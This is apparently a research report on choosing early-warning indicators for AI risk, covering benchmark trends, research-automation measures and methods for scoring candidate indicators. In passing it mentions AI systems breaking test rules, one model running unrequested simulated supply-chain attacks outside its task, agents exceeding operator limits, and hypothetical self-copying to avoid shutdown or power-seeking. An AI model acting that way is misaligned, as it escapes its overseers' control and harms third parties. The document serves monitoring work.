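The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 600 days of growth at the trend rate. METR regards none of the three figures as robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend. That judgement is reasonable, but monitors should be careful about relying on the trend, because an analyst who rejects surprising scores for not fitting it will never detect a jump. The cheating should also be recorded separately, since breaking the rules of a test is behaviour that loss-of-control indicators are meant to track.

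Faulty benchmark questions can hide progress and later create the appearance of it. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair real software. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembered the official solutions could pass the faulty tests, and its higher score would look like an advance in programming.

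Memorised answers are a wider problem. Sarma and colleagues cite research on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57% of the time, which suggests it may have been trained on the questions. They also describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public ranking, rather than the version it released. A monitoring team should therefore prefer tests with private questions, run by someone other than the developer, and record which version of the model was tested.

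### What happens near 100%

Percentages exaggerate progress in the middle of the scale and hide it at the ends. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model improves by the same amount on the logistic scale, the one METR uses to relate success to ability. Here each model multiplies the odds of solving a question by e² ≈ 7.4:

| Model | Score | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | – |
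| 2 | 28.0% | 23.0 points |
| 3 | 74.2% | 46.2 points |
| 4 | 95.5% | 21.3 points |
| 5 | 99.4% | 3.9 points |

An analyst looking only at the percentages would report a jump at model 3 and a slowdown at model 5, although ability rose by the same amount each time. Analysts can avoid most of this error by tracking the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), on a logarithmic scale, where p is the share of questions answered correctly. This method fails near 100%, because one more or one fewer correct answer changes the odds greatly.

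When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, leaving one problem unsolved. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the model then solved that problem too and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had to deal with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which complicates the comparison, but the corrections hardly account for a rise of this size. The benchmark clearly showed rapid progress but can no longer measure further gains, so a team that tracked it needs a successor, with at least one or two models scored on both.

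Saturation is common enough to plan for. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s.

### A broad index and a narrow series

Since any one test can fail in these ways, it is tempting to combine many into an index. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this for general ability. Its top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The index has recently grown by 14 or 15 points a year, depending on the edition, and because it grows by adding points instead of doubling, the formula becomes simpler:

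days ahead = 365 × (observed − expected) ÷ points gained per year

The two releases were 392 days apart, so the trend predicts a score of 165.0 or 166.1, which puts Astra between 22 and 51 days ahead. One point corresponds to about 25 days and the scores are rounded to whole points, so this lead is small and Astra was roughly on trend on this index.

Hacking ability has developed differently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measures how well they carry out cyberattacks without help. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows that by May 2026 the results were above the earlier trend. The Institute later tested an early version of Astra without OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out an unrequested attack through a software supplier on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3%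 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the result reflects both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. But someone monitoring only the general index would have had no reason to check hacking ability.

Averaging explains much of this. Suppose an index is the simple average of 20 tests, one of which measures hacking. If the hacking score rises 30 points above trend and the other scores stay on trend, the index rises 1.5 points above trend, which looks like noise. Epoch's method is more elaborate, but any broad index dilutes a change confined to one field.

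Narrow series are noisier because they use fewer tasks, and every extra series adds false alarms. Weapons and cyberattacks are already in the core of the agency's coverage list, so a hacking series is a natural candidate. Where possible, it should use tests of models without their safety filters, because OpenAI's public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. A series based on public versions could fall when a company improves its filters, even if the underlying model has become more dangerous.

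### Indicators that only companies can measure

Capability tests measure finished models, so if AI systems begin to speed up the research that produces the next models, the faster trend might be visible first inside AI companies. Sarma and colleagues propose tracking the share of AI research and engineering tasks that AI largely automates, and how much AI contributes to new research directions. They suggest that planners revise their longer timelines if the automated share of research exceeds 50%. They also argue that companies should standardise these measurements now, in formats that would let them share the results later through voluntary commitments or a government-brokered agreement.

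Anthropic already publishes one such figure. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude, its family of models, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. This would be a jump on almost any definition, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A new version of the rating model might apply "leads" more generously, which would raise the index without any change in the research. Anthropic could test for this by having an old and a new version rate the same work, and by asking outside raters to assess a random sample.

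Even an accurate measure of the share of research work done by AI would not show how much faster research is going. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 26 days' worth of the work instantly while the rest takes as long as before. The project now takes 74 days, so it goes about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger if AI also helps people with the remaining work, or smaller if the automated tasks weren't delaying the project.

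METR tried to measure the speed of improvement directly by examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewing staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the findings. By October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The figure on the company's own benchmark index was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Staff said that AI mostly assisted them and seldom worked fully on its own, which may be why the estimated gain is larger than 1.35.

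In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and because one person's speedup is not the same as the whole company's. An agency should also give very little weight to such a poll if it is offered as an indicator.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi points out that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise a steady rate of progress. When unreleased internal models are included, the rate itself appears to have changed. A public index can therefore stay on trend while progress inside one company speeds up. Outsiders who rely on public models may have to wait months to learn whether they saw a single jump or a change in the rate.

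The evidence has serious gaps. Anthropic had the right to censor confidential information, and it removed most of what METR had found most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which might tempt a company to exaggerate how fast it is progressing, although alarming findings could also deter investors or attract regulation.

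Outside tests provide weaker evidence on the same question. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 using ten business days of API access and five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. The evaluation, published in September, assessed whether AI had "dramatically accelerated" Anthropic's research or would now do so. It did not assess whether the company had crossed any specific threshold in its policies. After the longer investigation, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already, as thezvi reports. "Dramatic" is as open to interpretation as the "meaningfully improved assistance" that Pistillo singled out.

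There is also evidence that the benchmarks overstate what AI does for research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest. He finds that the length of tasks models can complete at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would predict. He makes little use of Anthropic data because the company has not released comparable detail. METR's newest results partly support him. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, and models also did worse than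 people at judging philosophical arguments.

Naam's criticism and METR's estimate can both be right. A company could double its rate of progress on tasks that software can check, while its models remained poor at choosing what to study. But they would justify different responses, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much the weaker skill holds research back. A useful report from a company would therefore need several figures at once. An agency could ask each large developer for these four every quarter:

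| Figure | What it would show | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research work that AI leads, assists with or does not touch | How far automation has spread | People outside the company rate a random sample |
| Rate of progress on a fixed set of tests, including unreleased models | Whether the slope has changed | An outside evaluator reruns some of the tests |
| Success rate on real research tasks, and how often people had to step in | Whether benchmark gains carry over to actual work | The evaluator reads a sample of task records |
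| Growth in the computing power used for research and training | Whether more hardware could explain faster progress | Compare with purchases and electricity use |

A company that would refuse to publish the figures might agree to give them to a government body in confidence. Until one does, research automation belongs on the agency's list as a candidate indicator with patchy data and high potential value, and the hacking series as a candidate with better data and a narrower purpose.

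## Scoring candidates against criteria

The agency's candidates differ in almost every respect. Research automation is highly relevant but has patchy data, while fraud losses are better documented but arrive late. The commonest way to compare such different things is a scoring procedure:

1. The team chooses criteria, such as relevance and data quality.
2. Experts rate every candidate on every criterion.
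3. The team gives each criterion a weight that reflects its importance.
4. For each candidate, the team multiplies the ratings by the weights and adds the results.
5. The team ranks the candidates by their totals.

With ratings r and weights w that add up to 1, the total is

score = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + wₙ × rₙ

The arithmetic takes minutes on a spreadsheet. The difficult decisions come in the first three steps, where small changes can alter the ranking.

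### Criteria for early warning

The agency needs criteria that suit early warning, with a written description of what each rating means. Without descriptions, two experts who hold the same view of an indicator may rate it differently, one giving it a 3 and the other a 4. The criteria and descriptions below are illustrative.

| Criterion | What the experts judge | Rating of 1 | Rating of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
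| Relevance | How closely the indicator follows the risk | No known path leads from it to the harm | It is an early stage of the harm or a necessary step towards it |
| Lead time | How long before the harm it changes | It changes after the harm | It changes at least a year before |
| Data quality | Whether the figures are complete, checkable and comparable over time | Occasional claims that nobody can check | A fixed method that outsiders can repeat |
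| Cost | Staff time needed to keep it current | Over 30 hours a month | Under four hours a month |
| Resistance to gaming | Whether an interested party can change the figure without changing the risk | A company produces the figure and can redefine it | An independent body measures it by its own method |
| Actionability | Whether somebody can act on a change | Nobody has a plan or the authority to act | A named official has both |

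Relevance is the vaguest of the six criteria. Forecasters can make it more precise by estimating an indicator's value of information, meaning how much knowing its outcome would improve a forecast of the risk.

Gaming is a problem whenever the monitored organisation controls an indicator's definition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that the AI company xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft safety policy but removed them from the final version of August 2025. Its model Grok 4 had exceeded the draft thresholds on hacking tests. Whatever the company's reasons, an indicator based on whether a company's model exceeds the company's own threshold would have stopped giving a warning, even though the model had not become any safer.

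The analyst time an indicator takes probably shouldn't be included in the sum of its scores. The two analysts have sixty hours a month, and a high score for relevance doesn't increase that. They can rank the candidates on the other criteria and then go down the list until the hours run out.

Actionability depends on the agency as much as on the indicator. If nobody has a plan for a sudden rise in hacking scores, the agency can write one, which raises the rating. A low actionability rating may therefore be a reason to prepare a response before deciding whether to drop the candidate.

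### How weights decide the order

Suppose experts rate two broad candidates from 1 to 5 on four of the criteria. The ratings are illustrative.

| | Relevance | Lead time | Data quality | Actionability | Equal weights | Weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.50 | 3.80 |
| Capability jumps | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.75 | 3.40 |

Capability jumps rank first when all criteria have equal weight. With the same expert ratings, incident reports rank first if actionability counts twice as much as each of the other criteria.

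The team can calculate where the order reverses. Let w be the weight of actionability, with the other three criteria sharing the rest equally. Incident reports then score 3 + 2w and capability jumps score 4.33 − 2.33w. These are equal when w is about 0.31, so raising the weight from 30% to 32% moves incident reports ahead of capability jumps. Nobody can defend a weight to within two percentage points, so the two candidates are too close to rank without first agreeing how much actionability matters.

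The ranking is just as sensitive to small changes in the ratings. With equal weights, one extra point on one criterion adds 0.25 to a candidate's total, which equals the gap between the candidates.

The team should agree on the weights before it sees the ratings, and publish both. Otherwise somebody who wants a particular indicator can choose weights that rank it first, and colleagues will have no way to notice.

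### The precedent in disease surveillance

Public health agencies have used scoring for over twenty years, because they also have more to monitor than their resources allow. The best-documented early case comes from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute. Balabanova, Gilsdorf and colleagues (2011) worried that diseases might be getting attention because of leaders' research interests, short-term politics and old habits. In *Communicable Diseases Prioritized for Surveillance and Epidemiological Research*, they scored 127 pathogens on ten criteria.

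Each criterion had three possible scores, −1, 0 and +1, with written definitions. For the case fatality rate, −1 meant that under 0.01% of cases were fatal and +1 meant over 1%. Institute staff proposed the scores and recorded their evidence, then discussed the scores with ten outside experts in a modified Delphi process. In a separate exercise, 86 experts gave each criterion a weight from 0 to 10, and the institute used the median. Case fatality received the highest weight, 9, while public attention and the trend in cases received the lowest, 5.

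The ten median weights add up to 69, so totals could run from −69 to +69 before the institute rescaled them to a range of 0 to 100. One step on case fatality was worth at least 9 ÷ 138 of the full range, or 6.5 points out of 100, so a single disputed score could easily move a pathogen past several others. Balabanova and colleagues therefore gave little importance to exact totals and sorted the pathogens into four priority groups, with 26 in the highest and 17 in the lowest.

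The experts discarded one proposed criterion, "emerging potential", because every infectious pathogen can emerge or re-emerge. A criterion on which all candidates score alike can't help rank them. The agency would have the same trouble with a criterion such as "importance for AI safety".

Professions disagreed about the weights. Epidemiologists and public health specialists gave the number of new cases a median weight of 8, compared with 5.5 among clinicians. Clinicians gave absence from work and school an 8, compared with 5 among the epidemiologists. Only eight clinicians took part, so their medians are rough, but the agency should expect similar disagreement. Police officers and machine-learning researchers would probably weigh lead time differently, and the result would then depend on how many of each the agency invited.

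The exercise placed hantavirus and the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in the highest group, up from the middle of a similar ranking in 2004. As a result, the institute planned a survey of how many people had been infected with hantavirus. *Communicable Diseases Prioritized According to Their Public Health Relevance, Sweden, 2013* reports that Sweden's public health agency compared several methods and found the German one best suited to its needs.

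Use by other agencies does not prove that the rankings are right. Balabanova and colleagues found their results plausible but did not test them against later outbreaks. Their list put the SARS coronavirus in the second group and other coronaviruses in the third, eight years before COVID-19 appeared. They could not have scored a virus that did not yet exist, but the case shows the limits of a ranking based largely on the known burden of known diseases. Many of the risks on the agency's coverage list have no comparable record of harm.

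The comparison with AI is also imperfect because the German list ranks pathogens, which are more like the risks in the Delphi survey than like indicators. AI indicators can be scored with the same procedure but need different criteria.

### Which choices change the ranking

A sensitivity test repeats the calculation with different assumptions to see what changes. *Prioritisation for future surveillance, prevention and control of 98 communicable diseases* (Klamer, Van Goethem et al., 2021) ran one on its disease ranking for Belgium. Eighty experts weighted 18 criteria in five groups, and 37 experts scored the diseases using fact sheets. The researchers then changed one choice at a time and compared each new top 20 with the original.

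| Change to the method | Diseases replaced in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Add "future risk" as a criterion | 1 |
| Use only the epidemiologists' weights | 2 |
| Use only the clinicians' weights | 0 |
| Use only the microbiologists' weights | 0 |
| Leave out experts who failed a consistency check | 0 |
| Stop correcting for the number of criteria in each group | 6 |
| Convert the experts' answers into numbers differently | 6 |

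Disagreement between professions had little effect on the list here, but two technical choices that few readers would think to question each replaced almost a third of it.

The first of these is about hidden weights. In the Belgian survey, the surveillance needs group contained seven criteria and the impact on public health group contained two. Klamer and colleagues divided each group's weight among its criteria so that groups with more criteria did not gain influence. They also ran a version without this division, in which larger groups did gain influence. They consider that version invalid for their survey but ran it because some experts might have misunderstood the question. The agency could make the same mistake if it split data quality into timeliness, completeness and accuracy but left relevance as a single criterion. Giving each criterion equal weight would then give data quality three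 times the influence of relevance.

The team must also choose how to convert each answer into a number. Suppose that in the agency's example, a lead-time rating of 2 means one month's warning and a 5 means a year's. If the agency can fully prepare in a month, the extra eleven months add little, and the team might count one month as a 4. With equal weights, incident reports would then average 4.0 and rank above capability jumps, which average 3.75. The team should ask how much each answer matters to the people who will respond, and test at least one alternative scale.

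The Belgian study also shows that a heavily weighted criterion can be scored by few experts. Its experts gave one of the two highest weights to whether a disease causes events that require public health action, which is close to what the agency means by actionability. On average, only 13 of the 37 scorers answered that question for a given disease, fewer than for any other criterion. An average doesn't show how many people answered, so the agency should report the number of scorers next to each one.

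### Reporting a range of ranks

A team can report a sensitivity test by publishing each candidate's best and worst rank. The table below does this for five candidates from earlier steps, again with illustrative ratings. The first ranking weights all four criteria equally. Each of the other four rankings gives half the total weight to a different criterion and one sixth to each of the other three.

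| Candidate | Relevance | Lead time | Data quality | Actionability | Rank with equal weights | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases of agents acting outside their operators' limits | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Hacking tests of models without safety filters | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Share of AI research that AI leads | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Fraud losses that banks report | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 to 5 |
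| How closely models can imitate a voice | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 to 5 |

If the team had two places to fill, the first two candidates would be a reasonable choice, since neither ever ranks below third. The share of research that AI leads ranks first when lead time carries the most weight and last when data quality does. It ranks in the middle under equal weights, which hides a disagreement about whether the agency should track something important that it can hardly measure.

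Some comparisons do not depend on the weights. The hacking tests score at least as high as voice imitation on every criterion, so no set of weights can put voice imitation ahead. Looking for such pairs first can shorten a list of forty candidates before anyone argues about weights.

### The same test on an AI scorecard

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives enough detail for outsiders to run these tests. It scores the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score takes one of seven values from 0% to 100%. One researcher first scored three of the four dimensions and another scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores.

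The weights form a tree in which each of the four dimensions counts for 25% of the total, and the criteria within a dimension divide its share. Covering the known risks well counts for 40% × 50% of risk identification, or 5% of the total. Having a way to feed the results of adversarial testing into risk models counts for 40% × 40% × 15% of the same dimension, or 0.6% of the total. The 65 criteria are therefore weighted unequally, and the first of these two counts about eight times as much as the second.

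The highest overall score was 34% and the median was 18%. These are the five leading companies:

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |

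If risk identification and risk analysis counted for 30% each and the other two dimensions for 20% each, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 32.6% to 32.1%. If risk treatment counted for 40% and the other three dimensions for 20% each, Google DeepMind would pass Meta by 21.8% to 21.0%. Both sets of weights are as easy to defend as the original. But Anthropic scores higher than G42 in all four dimensions, so it would stay ahead of G42 under any weights. The claim that Anthropic's policy scores above G42's is therefore better supported than a claim about which company came first.

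Other choices matter more than the weights. The assessment covers only what companies promise in their published policies, and it gives credit for having a process regardless of its quality. A company that sets a danger threshold far too high still gains points for setting one. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, uses a wider range of evidence and gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, the organisation behind the 65 criteria, also helped write the policy of G42, which came third. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

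The agency could easily give credit in the same way just because a process exists. For example, an expert might rate an indicator highly for data quality because its source has a long methods page, without checking whether the figures are right.

### Minimum requirements

Adding up ratings lets a strength make up for a weakness. This is reasonable when a slightly shorter lead time comes with much better data. But some weaknesses make an indicator useless. Suppose a candidate has a 5 for relevance, lead time and actionability, and a 1 for data quality because no company will release the figure. Its average is 4.0, higher than the 3.75 of a candidate with ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 3, so the agency would give one of its five places to an indicator it has no data for.

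Multiplying the ratings reduces this problem. *Prioritizing Zoonoses*, which reviews earlier disease rankings, lists a wildlife surveillance exercise in New Zealand that multiplied scores on three criteria, while a Canadian exercise added scores on ten. In the agency's case, multiplying would correctly rank the steadier candidate (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 192) above the one without data (5 × 5 × 1 × 5 = 125). But multiplication only penalises a fatal weakness and doesn't exclude the candidate, so the one without data would still beat a candidate with 3 for everything, which gets 81 and would at least produce readings.

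Under a minimum requirement, the team sets the lowest acceptable rating on certain criteria and removes any candidate that falls short before adding up the ratings.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how well 24 countries are prepared for risks from advanced AI, using 130 yes-or-no questions grouped under 22 indicators. It gives each country a tier on each indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D, based on which conditions the country meets, and does not sum scores at any stage.

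One indicator covers the resources a government commits to AI governance. For tier A, a country needs a permanent body or post, binding rules for the government's own use of AI, and at least one of the following: dedicated funding, a public register of government AI systems, training for civil servants, or a published audit. A country with everything except the permanent body or post would reach only tier C, although a simple count would credit it with five of the six items.

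Only six of the 24 countries reached tier S or A for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and a reader can look up in the rules what those six must have had in place. An average score would not show this. The report gives no overall scores or rankings of countries, which avoids having to decide how much good training offsets poor incident reporting.

Such conditions also have drawbacks. A country can miss a tier because of one "no", which in this assessment means that the researchers found no public evidence and may reflect a poor website. In the agency's case, one expert's choice between a 1 and a 2 could remove a candidate. The team should discuss every candidate that fails by a single point, and should set minimums only for qualities an indicator can't work without.

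The agency should probably set minimum scores for relevance, data quality and actionability. Lead time should have no minimum, because lagging indicators such as fraud losses can reveal routes to harm that nobody mapped. A minimum of 2 for data quality would remove the share of research that AI leads from the five ranked candidates. Cases of agents exceeding their limits would then rank first or second under all five sets of weights.

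Negotiating with companies or paying for a new measurement can improve poor data, but more work won't make an irrelevant indicator relevant. The agency could therefore keep a short development list of relevant candidates that the team removed because of poor data, with a named person responsible for each entry and research automation at the top.

### What expert surveys can contribute

Collecting ratings for forty candidates takes experts' time, so the agency might hope to reuse ratings from two large existing surveys that look useful at first. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate their agreement with 50 practices on a scale from −2 to 2. The practices were for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people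 across a wide range of mental tasks.

Reporting safety incidents averaged 1.72 and avoiding capability jumps averaged 0.64, compared with 1.39 across all 50 practices. Avoiding capability jumps also drew the most disagreement, at 16.2%. That percentage fits six people out of 37, which is possible because some questions were optional.

The surveyed experts gave their views on what companies should do, not on which indicators to monitor, so the low score for avoiding capability jumps doesn't show that they prefer incident reports as an indicator. An expert might reject a duty to avoid jumps because she thinks sudden progress is unavoidable, and for the same reason want somebody to watch for it closely.

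The other survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would be effective against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. Incident reporting, combined in one item with sharing security information, was among the most highly rated measures. Between 70% and 91% of the experts agreed that it would be effective, depending on the risk, and between 62% and 87% agreed that independent audits of models before release would be.

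These percentages are the shares of experts who agreed, not estimates of how much risk a measure would remove. The survey also assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well, and that competent regulators would oversee the companies. The incident data available to the agency come mostly from newspapers and volunteers. Support for a well-run reporting system is little evidence about the value of counting those entries, although it strengthens the case for building a better system.

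Both surveys give some support for rating incident information as relevant, because experts are unlikely to want companies to report information they think is useless. Neither survey covers its lead time, data quality or cost, so the agency will have to collect those ratings itself. It could borrow the surveys' practical design. Participants in Schuett and colleagues' survey took a median of 11 minutes to answer and could choose "I don't know" instead of guessing. Rating forty candidates on four criteria would take 160 questions, which is too many for one sitting, so the agency could give each expert ten candidates from their own field and have several people rate each candidate.

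## Scoring candidates by how much they would change a forecast

A relevance rating measures how close an indicator is to the harm, but not how much anyone would learn from watching it. An event may be a necessary step towards a disaster but so likely to happen anyway that forecasters have already allowed for it. Value of information is a stricter test, which measures how much a well-informed forecaster expects her estimate of the risk to change once she learns the indicator's outcome.

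The test requires the risk to be stated as a yes-or-no question that can be settled by a fixed date. "Loss of control" is too vague, but the agency might ask whether AI agents acting outside their operators' limits will cause at least $1 billion of damage before 2030. Each indicator must be turned into the same kind of question. For a score on a hacking test, the team could ask whether any model will reach 50% by June 2027. The indicator "fires" if the answer turns out to be yes.

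### What a forecaster has to supply

For each indicator, the forecaster estimates three numbers:

- the probability p that the indicator fires
- the risk if it fires
- the risk if it does not

Together these determine the risk as she sees it today:

current risk = p × risk if it fires + (1 − p) × risk if it does not

A team can therefore ask for the current risk and calculate one of the other numbers. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, did this after asking for the current risk, the probability that the indicator fires, and the risk if it fires.

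The formula can also show whether a forecaster's estimates are consistent. Suppose she puts the current risk at 5%, the chance that an indicator fires at 40%, and the risk if it fires at 20%. The last two estimates imply a current risk of at least 0.4 × 20% = 8%, which contradicts her estimate of 5%. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often made this mistake at first, so their survey checked each answer and prompted people to revise inconsistent ones.

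### Working out the value

Suppose the agency's forecasters put the risk of the $1 billion loss at 5%. Indicator A is an outside evaluator's finding that a model can copy itself to other servers and avoid shutdown. Indicator B is a new record on a general knowledge test. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Probability of firing | Risk if it fires | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator A | 0.2 | 15% | 2.5% |
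| Indicator B | 0.5 | 6% | 4% |

The variance of a yes-or-no event, r × (1 − r), where r is the risk, is a simple measure of uncertainty. It is highest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain either way. At a risk of 5%, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. No indicator could remove more than this, because learning the answer itself would reduce the variance to zero.

The expected reduction in variance is

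p × (risk if it fires − current risk)² + (1 − p) × (risk if it does not − current risk)²

- for A, 0.2 × 0.10² + 0.8 × 0.025² = 0.0025, or 5.3% of the maximum
- for B, 0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.01² = 0.0001, or 0.2% of the maximum

A is worth 25 times as much as B, even though B is more than twice as likely to fire. A fifth of A's value comes from cases where it does not fire, because several years without such a finding would be mildly reassuring.

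An indicator that is certain to fire scores zero, even if it sounds alarming. A grave event can also score zero if it has no bearing on the chosen risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a collection of data and code, includes the example of a forecaster called Eve. Eve puts the chance that a cybersecurity breach will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030 at 15%, and the chance that AI will eventually cause an existential catastrophe at 3%. The breach would not change her 3% forecast, so it scores zero for that risk. It would matter for a forecast of harm from cyberattacks, so the agency needs a separate calculation for each risk on its coverage list.

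In decision theory, value of information usually means the expected improvement in a decision, which depends on what someone could do differently. The forecasting version measures only how much an indicator would change a forecast, so an indicator could score well even if the agency had no way to respond to it. Actionability therefore has to remain a separate criterion.

### The formula for small risks

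McCaslin and colleagues used a logarithmic measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in place of variance. For a risk that moves from r to q, it is

D(q, r) = q × ln(q ÷ r) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − r))

The value of an indicator is the average of D over its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The maximum, which is again the value of learning the final answer, is −r × ln(r) − (1 − r) × ln(1 − r). Dividing by this maximum makes values comparable across forecasters, since someone who starts at one in a million has very little uncertainty to remove.

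The table adds an indicator C, which fires half the time and moves the 5% risk to 10% or to zero.

| | Share of maximum, by variance | Share of maximum, by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator A | 5.3% | 10.3% |
| Indicator B | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Indicator C | 5.3% | 18.1% |

A and C tie on variance, but C scores much higher on the logarithmic measure because it can rule the risk out. Variance depends on changes in percentage points, while the logarithmic measure depends on ratios. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point but a tenfold increase, so the logarithmic measure suits very small risks. If the agency mainly cares about expected losses, variance is a better fit, because a fall from 10% to 5% reduces expected damage as much as a fall from 5% to zero. It could use both measures and look closely at any candidate whose rank differs between them.

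### Questions built into conditional trees

A conditional tree is like a causal graph with probabilities on its branches, except that the links need not be causal. An event belongs in the tree if it would change the forecast, even if it is only a symptom. McCaslin and colleagues used these trees to find informative questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000.

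The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and three superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record on short-term questions. In an interview of about an hour, each person gave a probability of extinction and then named events that would raise it a lot, usually one that could happen by 2030, one by 2050 and one by 2070. Each event had to be at least 10% likely. Interviewees could win $1,000 if their idea led to one of the most valuable questions. Staff then turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions, leaving a few unfinished.

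Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used these quick answers, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to pick a shorter list. The same eight people then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. In total, they rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold Markets, although one or two people skipped some of them. These five scored highest:

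| Event | Deadline | Mean probability | Mean ratio of risk if it fires to current risk | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts judge the world's response ineffective | 2050 | 6% | 23 | 6.34% |
| AI systems keep many people from their money, from voting, from travelling or from similar basic activities | 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.55% |
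| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% |
| Experts consider extinction-level pathogens possible and soon affordable | 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37% |

The best platform question, whether OpenAI will announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the problem of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, interview questions were on average nine times as informative as platform questions (p = .025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

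The comparison is somewhat lopsided because most of the interview questions had survived a filter for informativeness, while the researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that platforms don't try to maximise value of information. The result still supports asking experts directly what would change their minds, because popularity is a poor guide to what is informative. The interview questions were nine times as informative as the platform questions, but the average interview question for 2030 still scored only 1.2% of the maximum, so nearly all of the uncertainty about extinction would remain after learning its answer.

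The top question also shows why a high value is not enough for early warning. If AI had killed a million people, the agency would know without a dashboard, so lead time must also remain a criterion.

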